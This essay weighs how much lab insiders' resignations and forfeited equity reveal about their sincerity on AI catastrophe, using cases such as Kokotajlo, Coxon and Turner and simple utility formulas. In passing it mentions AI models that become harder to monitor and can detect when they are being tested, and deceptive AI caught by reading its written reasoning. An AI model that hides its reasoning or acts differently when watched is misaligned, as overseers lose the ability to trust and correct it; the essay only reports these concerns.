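Equity at frontier labs can be worth a lot even to people who stay only briefly. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That is about six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google when it went public. An investor told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists at a startup in its fourth major funding round could receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. An employee receiving OpenAI's 2025 average would forfeit about $750,000 by leaving just before a six-month vesting cliff. These figures give a sense of scale, but Coxon's grant came from a different company and could have been far above or below any average.

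The size of a forfeiture depends on what the person could have kept by acting differently. Kokotajlo could have kept all his vested units by signing. Coxon could have secured the first part of his grant by waiting two months. The rest was payment for years of work he had not done, and he could now spend those years earning money elsewhere, so counting the whole grant as a loss would exaggerate his sacrifice.

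The size of the sacrifice also depends on how likely the company is to carry out its threat. Coxon's loss was certain under the rule he described, because he had not reached the cliff, but Kokotajlo's was uncertain. Some people who discussed OpenAI's terms online doubted that a court would let it cancel vested equity. One, who admitted to not being a lawyer, suggested that departing employees could satisfy the terms by having their own lawyers draft a plain promise not to sue. If a $1.7 million holding had a 50 percent chance of being cancelled, the expected loss would be $850,000.

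Equity that the owner cannot sell is also worth less than its official price. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company went public. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He thought they could plausibly lose half their value and were unlikely to double. Someone in that position might reasonably accept much less than $700,000 in cash for them.

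A loss also hurts more when the person has little else. One way to allow for this is to assume that every doubling of wealth improves a person's life by the same amount, so that every halving makes it worse by the same amount. The natural logarithm, written ln, has this property. The cost of a loss is then

ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after)

Someone who loses 85 percent of their wealth keeps 15 percent, so the cost is ln(1 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.90. Halving a person's wealth costs 0.69, so Kokotajlo's potential loss equals almost three halvings.

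By the same formula, the sacrifice in giving away 80 percent of one's wealth is ln(1 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.61. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away that share, which would make their sacrifice look nearly as great as the one Kokotajlo risked. But a founder with $5 billion would still have $1 billion, and the founder's family would have to give up almost nothing that money can buy. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats a fall from $2 billion to $1 billion as being as bad as a fall from $600,000 to $300,000.

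A formula that gives less weight to losses among the very rich produces a very different comparison. Suppose the severity of a loss is 1 ÷ (wealth after) minus 1 ÷ (wealth before), with wealth in millions of dollars. A fall from $2 million to $300,000 then has a severity of about 2.83, and a fall from $5 billion to $1 billion has a severity of 0.0008. The first loss is about 3,500 times as bad as the second, whereas the logarithm made it only 18 percent worse. The logarithm is reasonable for comparing people of roughly similar wealth, but neither formula is the correct one, and a comparison between an employee and a billionaire depends almost entirely on which formula the observer picks.

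Net worth doesn't include future earnings, so they are easy to forget. Kokotajlo was 31 when he spoke to the Times and had experience AI companies pay highly for. Salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start above $200,000, excluding equity. Someone with those prospects can recover from a loss that would ruin a person close to retirement.

These considerations fit into one expression:

q × ln((W + F + d·E) ÷ (W + F))

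Here E is the official value of the equity, d is the fraction of that value left after a discount for being hard to sell, and q is the chance of losing the equity. W is the person's other wealth, and F is their expected savings from future earnings. The table applies this to Kokotajlo's figures of $1.7 million in equity and $300,000 in other wealth. The discount, the future savings and the chance of cancellation are invented, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

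| Assumption | Cost | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full value, certain cancellation, no future savings | 1.90 | 85% of wealth |
| Equity worth half its official value | 1.34 | 74% |
| $1 million in future savings | 0.50 | 40% |
| 50% chance of cancellation | 0.25 | 22% |

The 85 percent figure can therefore fall to 22 percent under assumptions that are not extreme. The last row probably does not describe how Kokotajlo saw the choice, because he wrote as if he had already lost the units. Even so, 22 percent of one's wealth, counting future savings, is a lot to pay for the right to criticize a former employer.

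Speaking out can also change future earnings. If Kokotajlo had expected his criticism to cost him half of the $1 million in future savings, the cost in the third row would rise from 0.50 to 0.99. If he had expected it to bring him better-paid work, the cost would fall. To get the net cost, an observer would also have to subtract the value of any esteem he expected, which the formula gives no way to estimate.

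### Fear of extinction, distrust and free speech

Kokotajlo's refusal is direct evidence that he valued being able to criticize OpenAI more than the money he expected to lose. It is weaker evidence of his reasons. Someone might want that freedom because they think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or because they think a catastrophe is unlikely but consider OpenAI's leaders reckless. Someone with no strong views on either question might refuse a lifelong ban on criticism on principle. One online commenter who doubted that AI takeover was a significant risk still called Kokotajlo's behavior heroic. Praising him required no sacrifice, so this does not show that the commenter would have done the same, but the principle clearly appeals to people who do not share the fear.

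Kokotajlo's actions once he was free to speak fit all of these motives. The open letter he helped organize asked companies to stop using agreements that silence employees, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and to tolerate open criticism. He also told the Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI employees believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in the test. Someone who makes a specific allegation like this risks being contradicted, unlike someone who gives a general warning about extinction. But the allegation is about a company's conduct, so it is better evidence of distrust than of a belief that humanity might die out.

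The evidence for that belief comes mainly from what he did before he resigned. By his own account, he had revised his forecasts as AI improved and pressed Altman in private to change course, when he had no public audience to impress. His belief would also have made the sacrifice easier. If he thought there was a 70 percent chance of a catastrophe that would make his savings worthless before he could spend them, he would expect to miss the money only in the other 30 percent of cases. His expected loss would then be 0.3 × 1.90, or 0.57, compared with the full 1.90 for someone who expected no catastrophe. This resembles Spence's job market, where a signal works because it is easier for one kind of person to send than for another. But anyone who expects AGI soon might also expect OpenAI equity to become enormously valuable if things go well, which would make it harder to give up.

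Kokotajlo's refusal makes it considerably more likely that he was sincere, but it doesn't support his particular estimate of the risk. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent and distrusted OpenAI as much as he did could easily have made the same choice.

Coxon's case is different because the reports describe no agreement that would have silenced him if he had stayed until November. As far as they show, he could have waited two months, collected the equity and then published the same warning. Forfeiting the equity let him leave Anthropic and speak two months sooner.

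That makes sense if he meant what he wrote. In September 2026, the end of the decade was about 40 months away, so two months was about 5 percent of the time left. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by then has reason to hurry. He may also have been unwilling to spend two more months helping to build something he feared. Someone who merely disliked a new job would more likely have stayed until the vesting date, if the sum was large.

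Grievance against Anthropic does not explain Coxon's departure very convincingly either. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it might do under pressure to race, and about models that were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when people were testing them. He did distrust the race itself, and in his posts he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios quotes him as writing that no other human activity was as dangerous. Fear of the technology explains more of his departure than of Kokotajlo's refusal, and an employer's past behavior explains less. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, since colleagues who agreed with him stayed.

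Leaving before his equity vested also made Coxon's warning more persuasive, because he could say that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He could not have said that in November, with newly vested shares. This is a legitimate reason to leave early, since a sincere person wants to be believed. But the added credibility would be just as useful to someone who wanted attention, and it may have made up for part of the money he lost.

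His remaining stake in OpenAI complicates the claim that he had nothing to gain. If talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and attracts investors, as Bender and Hanna argue, his warning could have made that stake more valuable. If such talk leads to strict regulation or a pause, the stake could lose value, and the warning would have cost him more than his Anthropic equity. Kokotajlo is in much the same position if he still holds the OpenAI units he was prepared to lose. People can also speak against their own holdings without fearing extinction. Ho publicly called frontier labs overvalued while unable to sell his own shares, because he thought they were spending too much.

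Forlini complained that Coxon never said what the public should do about the danger. The omission weakens Coxon's post as a call to action, but it also makes the post poor lobbying, because someone trying to win rules that favored a particular company would have had reason to propose some.

How much Coxon's lost equity adds to this depends on his other wealth. He said he had spent three years at the two companies, so he had probably worked at OpenAI for more than two of them, and his equity there may be substantial. If the shares due to vest in November were worth as much as everything else he owned, giving them up meant losing half his wealth, a loss of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. If they were worth a tenth as much, the loss was about 0.10, which someone who mainly wanted a large audience might have accepted.

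## Resigning in protest

OpenAI's exit terms and Anthropic's vesting cliff attached a specific financial cost to what Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Most insiders who resign in protest face no such rule. They keep whatever has vested and lose what they might have earned by staying, so their sacrifice is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate.

### What leaving costs and what it brings

A person who resigns loses the difference between their old and new annual pay, multiplied by the number of years they would otherwise have stayed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher earning $1 million a year in salary and stock leaves for a nonprofit that pays $300,000. The loss is $1.4 million if the researcher would have stayed another two years, but only $175,000 if they would have left in three months. If the researcher instead moves to a rival lab for the same $1 million, the loss is zero. In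 all three cases, the researcher could truthfully claim to have left a million-dollar job.

People who resign also lose things other than money. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) gives a Chinese account of interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which New York magazine published in October 2026. One person compared leaving a lab to giving up citizenship, and Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. People who leave lose colleagues, computing power and early knowledge of what the next models can do. Coxon said that staying helps people cope with feeling powerless, since they can at least watch the next model being trained. Losing that access may therefore be hardest for those who are most afraid.

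Public criticism may also make someone harder to hire, though Jan Leike criticized OpenAI when he left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. A lab has little reason to mind criticism of a competitor, so someone who criticizes every lab, as Coxon did, probably takes a bigger risk.

Leaving has benefits besides the attention it attracts. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks, according to Fortune (2026). Leaving can also be a relief to someone who has come to dislike the work, and it can lead to a good job elsewhere.

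### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organization gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps them trying for longer. Managers pay more attention to critics who might leave, but critics who do leave can no longer argue from inside.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised objections for months before he left. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign that began over Google's sales to US immigration agencies and grew into an attempt to stop a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use companies' AI for any lawful purpose, which Turner feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.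 He also used vacation days to write 25 pages of alternative contract terms, which he sent to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. In April 2026 Google signed a deal without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Turner left.

Turner had hoped to use other people's threats to resign as leverage. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a threat from Dean alone might be enough. By that reasoning, his own resignation could not change much, and Google had already signed, so resigning makes little sense as a bargaining move. He wrote that he could not do any more work after the signing, which suggests that he mainly wanted to stop taking part.

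Like Kokotajlo, who pressed Altman to change course, others raised objections before resigning. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Employees can also object without resigning, as current employees did when they joined former ones in signing the June 2024 open letter (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

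Hirschman noticed that exit does not always free people from the problem. A customer who switches brands is rid of the bad product, but parents who take their children out of a failing public school still live in a town full of its graduates. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because an engineer who leaves Anthropic is still as exposed to what its models do as everyone else. Resigning ends only the engineer's own contribution, and perhaps draws more attention to the warning. By contrast, someone who objects to building weapons may resign simply to stop building them.

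Resignation therefore suits people who fear being complicit better than it suits people who only want to prevent a disaster. On its own, a resignation is better evidence of what a person is unwilling to do than of what they expect to happen.

### Nine departures

The table covers nine people who left a frontier lab or its parent company and explained why. Accounts of their departures give no dollar figure for what any of them lost.

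| Person | Left | Role | Stated reason | Known financial loss | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | AI researcher | To speak freely about AI risk | None reported | None reported |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of the superalignment team | Products took priority over safety | None reported | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Head of policy research | More independence and freedom to publish | None reported | Founded AVERI, an AI auditing organization |
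| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Safety lead | Fear of the race to build AGI | None reported | None reported |
| Alex Turner | DeepMind, 2026, after the April deal | AI safety researcher | Pentagon contract | Salary, amount unstated | Unemployed as of July 2026 |
| Bilal Chughtai | DeepMind, summer 2026 | AGI safety researcher | Time to avoid catastrophe may be running out | None reported | Unnamed role in reducing catastrophic risk |
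| Josh Engels | DeepMind, August 2026 | AGI safety researcher | Danger of unsafe superintelligence | Declined offers from two labs, amounts unstated | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| Robert O'Callahan | DeepMind, September 2026 | Worked on AI chips | AI is advancing too fast | Salary, amount unstated | None reported |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | Company culture not careful enough | None reported | None reported |

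Not all of these people resigned in protest in the strict sense of objecting to their employer's own conduct. Hinton left so he could talk about AI without weighing the effect on Google, which he said at the time had acted responsibly. Brundage left mostly to do work he thought he could do better from outside. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Engels had enjoyed working at DeepMind. Leike, Turner and Robinson are clearer cases because each made accusations against their employer.

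### Fear of catastrophe and other reasons

Hinton, Adler, Chughtai, Engels and O'Callahan said their main concern was the development of dangerous AI. Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Adler called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" and wrote that no lab had solved alignment. Chughtai said researchers know very little about how to make AI systems reliably want what people want, and that progress on this problem was falling behind progress in AI's abilities. Engels thought there was a real but hard-to-quantify chance of serious harm within five years.

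Most of those who resigned blamed the race between companies more than their own employer. That fits their fear, since a reckless rival could cause the same disaster. But it also makes leaving a particular company harder to explain, because quitting DeepMind does not slow down the other labs in the race.

Leike and Robinson had more specific complaints about OpenAI. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, so his complaint probably came from a belief that such AI is dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, where he says that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted labs to be run with the rigor of nuclear plants,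 where an ordinary mistake does not lead to disaster. His argument depends less on extinction than Leike's, since someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still agree with him. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Turner resigned mainly over military work. He argues that the Pentagon deal increases existential risk, because one of the best ways to catch a deceptive AI is to read its written reasoning, and a secure military data center would probably lack people trained to do so. But he makes this argument in an appendix. In the body of the essay, he says his campaign grew out of anger after federal officers killed two people in January 2026, and that his phone regularly shows him a picture of one of them. His resignation is good evidence that he cares about how governments use AI, but much weaker evidence that he fears extinction.

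Two other Google employees resigned over such issues without citing fear of extinction. René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security, resigned in June 2026 over Google's military ties and its retreat from environmental and ethical commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). In October, the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori left over military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. But her farewell letter also called the race to deploy AI agents a terrible idea, so the two groups' concerns overlap.

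Very few people who objected to the Pentagon deal left because of it. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified AI contracts, but when Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the deal. If ten more had left quietly, the total would still be about 2 percent of the number who signed. So people rarely resign even over moral objections that nobody accuses them of faking, and the same is probably true of concerns about extinction risk.

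A contract also has a date, whereas the risk of extinction, if it is growing, grows a little with each model, so someone worried about it can always wait for the next one before resigning. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, O'Callahan (2025) describes asking colleagues about AI risk as he traveled between DeepMind offices that year. He also asked whether Google's chatbot would follow OpenAI's into erotic conversation, and some people said they would quit if it did. He found it interesting that this was "a brighter red line for them than the existential threats". Like a contract, a new chatbot feature gives everyone the same day on which to resign.

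不懂经 reads the New York interviews as suggesting that people leave when they lose trust in the companies and their leaders. By that account, the eight interviewees had known about the risks all along, and some had joined a lab because of them. Coxon decided to leave after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left there too. He said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic justified its work by portraying its competitors as evil.

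A fear that someone has had for years cannot explain why they left in a particular month. Losing trust in their leaders can explain the timing, although they might not have left over that alone. These resignations are therefore more direct evidence of how insiders see their leaders than of how likely they think extinction is.

### Vested shares and waiting jobs

Robinson's essay drew cynical responses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes one reader who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. A Hacker News commenter joked that such people have made enough money from AI and can now say whatever they like about it.

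The complaint has some force in Robinson's case. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he spent three and a half years at OpenAI. If his first grant vested evenly over four years, he already had seven-eighths of it, though he may have received later grants. A resignation that forfeits little money adds little to his word, but it doesn't suggest that he is lying. The disclosure rule is still a good idea, because it would let outsiders work out costs that they now have to guess.

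Hinton also had little future pay to lose, in his case because he was 75 when he left Google and had already won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. A young researcher would have risked much more by leaving. But Hinton also needed attention less than a young researcher would, which partly makes up for the smaller risk as evidence that he was sincere.

Leike moved to a rival, which makes his departure resemble an ordinary job change. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reports that two of DeepMind's best-known researchers left for rivals within 48 hours of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's early chatbots, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. Shazeer had left Google before, frustrated that it was too slow to turn research into products, which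 is almost the opposite of Leike's complaint. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

People who move between rivals give up colleagues, projects and often unvested equity, just as protesters do. The new employer can make up for the lost money, so these losses do not distinguish a protest from a better offer. Leike differs from Jumper in that he had argued with OpenAI's leaders and then criticized them publicly. His choice of Anthropic suggests that he wanted to continue alignment research at a company he trusted more, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody should build frontier AI. His Anthropic equity later became very valuable, but this is weak evidence about his motives because he could not have counted on it in 2024.

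Ordinary turnover also makes resignations harder to interpret. Someone who has already decided to leave for other reasons can add a warning about extinction to the announcement and risk only giving offense. Observers can treat a resignation as a sacrifice only if they have some reason to think the person would have stayed without that concern.

Engels offers a fairly good signal. He said he had liked his work at DeepMind, which anyone could say, but he also said he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR. Either company could contradict him if this were false. He gave up the difference between what they offered and what METR pays, though he did not disclose how much that was.

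Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, presents Turner's resignation as a response to the Pentagon deal rather than a longer-standing plan. But Turner wrote that he had been thinking about leaving since February and would probably have stayed only "a few more months" without the deal. By that estimate, resigning over the deal cost him a few months' pay. His refusal to join a competitor may have been a larger sacrifice. He pointed out that people who move between labs usually collect a huge bonus, and said he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed.

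Dean's departure shows how easily people can see a protest where there may not have been one. In 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner argued that he should resign to honor it. When Dean left Google in August 2026, Turner added a note crediting him with doing so, but admitted that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon deal. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* says that Dean wanted to try something new and was starting a company with a colleague, with Google as a founding investor. That investment would be unusual if he had left in protest.

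### OpenAI's shrinking safety staff

One person's departure can have many causes, but a cluster of departures is harder to attribute to chance. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Goldman names eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, in addition to Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the superalignment team together.

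The fall is large. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that about 14 of the 30 left in eight months. If a fifth of such a group left in an ordinary year, a rate made up for illustration, about four would have left in that time.

However, the count has several weaknesses. It was one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo was a critic who had left the company in April. It was also unclear who belonged in the group, because OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team in May and some of its members had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He also did not compare departures among safety staff with those in the rest of OpenAI, where a shift toward products may have driven out other researchers too. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people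 "individually giving up".

Some of them had given up on OpenAI but not on building frontier AI, since Leike and Wu both went to Anthropic. The number of departures is therefore better evidence that safety researchers had lost confidence in OpenAI than that they expected extinction. Hirschman's theory also implies that each departure made it harder for those who remained to win arguments inside the company. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalized, which would have given them another reason to leave.

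### Which resignations say the most

A specific reason is more informative than a vague one because other people can check it. Two researchers left different labs in the same week of February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and the possibility that ChatGPT could manipulate users. Kim (2026) complained that month about employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then vanish.

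Sharma may have been as sincere as Hitzig, but his letter gives observers little to test because the world can be in peril in many ways. OpenAI, by contrast, could have contradicted Hitzig by dropping its advertising plans. Turner's essay is even more open to challenge because he gives dates, quotes his own messages, and names powerful people who he says failed to act, any of whom could dispute his account. As with Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft, though, the details mostly support the particular complaint. Hitzig's reasons, for example, don't show whether she expects AI to kill everyone.

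Leaving without another job makes it less likely that a better offer was the real motive. This is weaker evidence when the person could easily find work, since a DeepMind researcher whom other labs want to hire can afford a few months without pay. A lower-paid job that fits the warning, such as Engels's at METR, can be better evidence than unemployment because the sacrifice continues for as long as the person stays. Brundage's auditing organization fits his stated view that companies should not evaluate themselves. But founding an organization also brings influence, so it is less clear that he gave anything up.

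Knowing what each person lost by resigning would help most in judging their sincerity, but the loss is unknown in nearly all these cases. For the nine people in the table, observers have to infer it from how long they had worked at the lab and where they went next.

What people said and did before resigning can partly make up for missing financial details, and O'Callahan left an unusually good record. In November 2025, while still working on chips at DeepMind, he wrote on his blog that AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity" and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed because he thought his work was far removed from improving AI's abilities. The list of posts in *Eyes Above The Waves* (O'Callahan, 2026) shows that he had signed a petition about pacing frontier AI by July 2026 and posted his resignation email in September. In October he wrote about what New Zealand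 should do about AI.

His stated reason for leaving also follows from his earlier reason for staying. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report, says he told colleagues that their team's goal was to make AI much cheaper and faster to run, and that AI was already advancing too quickly. He could no longer tell himself that his work hardly mattered. To fake this record, he would have had to start writing ten months in advance, on a personal blog that also has posts about hiking and the Lord's Prayer.

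Extinction was not his only concern, since the disasters he had in mind in 2025 included mass unemployment and human irrelevance. He later wrote that the danger from superintelligence was real but uncertain. His faith also affected his decision to quit. He told colleagues that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the consequences of his work, so someone with the same forecast but without that conviction might have stayed. He stayed for at least ten months after writing that AI would probably be disastrous, so anyone who judged his sincerity only by whether he had quit would have been wrong until September 2026.

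## Warning of catastrophe while staying at the lab

O'Callahan eventually resigned, but many other insiders who warn of catastrophe have not. Critics respond that anyone who truly believed their work might help kill everyone would quit. Few believers quit, so staying is only weak evidence of insincerity, but that doesn't explain why a believer would want to stay.

### When a believer should stay

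Someone who wants to lower the risk has to compare keeping the job with leaving it to a replacement and doing something else. Let s be the amount by which the person's work at the lab lowers the chance of extinction, and r the amount by which a replacement's work would lower it. Let o be the effect of whatever the person would do outside the lab, and w the effect of the warning that a resignation sends. Staying does more good if

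s − r > o + w

An alignment researcher who believes AI could cause extinction could feel obliged to stay at a lab, but that conclusion can depend on estimating a hypothetical successor's work more precisely than anyone can. Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher's work lowers the chance of extinction by 10 in a million and a replacement's would lower it by 7. Staying then lowers the chance by an extra 3 in a million. Leaving lowers it by 2.5 in a million, 2 through outside work and 0.5 through the resignation itself. With 8 billion people alive, the difference of 0.5 in a million is worth 4,000 lives on average. But if the replacement would lower the chance by 8 in a million instead of 7, leaving would be better by the same amount.

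The researcher's influence counts towards s too. A less worried replacement might run the same experiments just as well but never object to a launch, and someone outside the lab would learn of the launch too late to object.

The formula is less favorable to people who make models more capable. A believer in that job who would be replaced by an equally good engineer does little extra harm by staying, but also does no good. Even a modestly useful job elsewhere would be better, unless the believer has some influence over what the lab does.

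A researcher's choice to stay at a lab differs from the lab's choice to keep building. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. But one researcher's resignation doesn't give a rival the lead, so the race is a better explanation for why Anthropic keeps building than for why any particular person keeps working there.

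### A conclusion that pays well

The formula leaves out pay, which strongly favors staying. Someone who wants to stay might therefore convince themselves that staying does the most good, without noticing that their wish to stay led them to that conclusion. They would say "I can do more from the inside" as readily as someone who had weighed the question fairly, so an observer learns almost nothing from hearing it.

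Someone who stays at a lab may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and fool themselves only about how much their staying helps. Critics overlook this possibility when they argue that insiders who stay can't believe their own warnings.

Wealth does not remove the temptation. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, said that clients with a lot of equity still often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

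Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, until the release of ChatGPT made this impossible to keep believing. His account shows how a capable researcher can believe whatever the work requires, but his rationalization depended on doubting the danger. Hubinger and Marks warn of the danger openly, which makes their jobs harder to justify. If they are fooling themselves, it is more likely about the good they do by staying.

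### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio published this account in October 2026 as part of an appeal to researchers at frontier labs. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks, but asked them to leave anyway if they truly put safety first. In his view, safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejected the arguments that America must beat China and that each company must beat its rivals, and doubted that governments would regulate in time.

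If he is right, s is smaller than researchers think. Suppose commercial pressure cancels a fifth of the benefit of safety work, whoever does it. In the earlier example, the researcher's benefit falls from 10 to 8 and the replacement's from 7 to 5.6. Staying then adds 2.4, so leaving is slightly better.

Bengio has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you". But LawZero also strengthens his argument, because researchers with a well-funded alternative can leave a lab without giving up as much useful work. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

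The effect of a mass departure would depend on who left. A lab that lost fifty of its best model builders at once could not replace them quickly and would probably slow down. If it lost fifty safety researchers instead, it could keep building at the same speed with fewer people inside to object. Bengio's appeal is therefore more convincing for safety-minded readers who train models than for those who test them for dangerous behavior.

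The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* challenges safety researchers more forcefully. It predicts that they will leave as they notice that their estimates of doom are not falling despite their efforts, and argues that labs try to keep them because their presence is good for business. Staying does have that drawback, since a respected critic on the payroll can make a reckless company look careful. But whether estimates of doom fall is an unfair test of a researcher's work, because one researcher could lower the risk slightly while other people raised it a great deal.

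Some researchers defend staying more simply, by saying they are less pessimistic. In the online debate *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter refuses to back a ban on AGI because it is politically unrealistic, and adds that alignment is probably not so hard that every current plan will fail. Someone who thinks current methods might work has an obvious reason to help improve them.

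### Hubinger and Amodei respond to Coxon

In his reply endorsing Coxon's warning, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In Stanciuc's reading, both men accepted that a company that stops alone may be replaced by a worse one, but only Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to stay, and he resigned.

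Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence of honesty than his estimate of 10 percent. Someone looking for an excuse to keep a job in alignment would rather report that alignment was going well. The remark was also awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. But a missing plan is a reason to employ more alignment researchers, so he could still be rationalizing his decision to stay.

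Marks was similarly unflattering. According to Nolan, he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Someone defending the companies would have left out the commercial pressure. His observation that senior employees worry more is harder to interpret, because they tend to have both the most influence and the most equity.

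OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The blogger complains that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, while Amodei's essay, published the day before he spoke to CNN, said that slowing down did not mean halting training.

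Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had looked for a "middle way", but he now thought AI's abilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

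In November, Amodei (2026) returned in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to a "haunting question" from about 2016, before he founded Anthropic, of whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if Amodei is right that choices matter, this justifies building AI only for someone who would choose better than their replacement, and people tend to judge themselves generously on that point. Bengio notes that every American lab claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, a claim that can be true of at most one of them.

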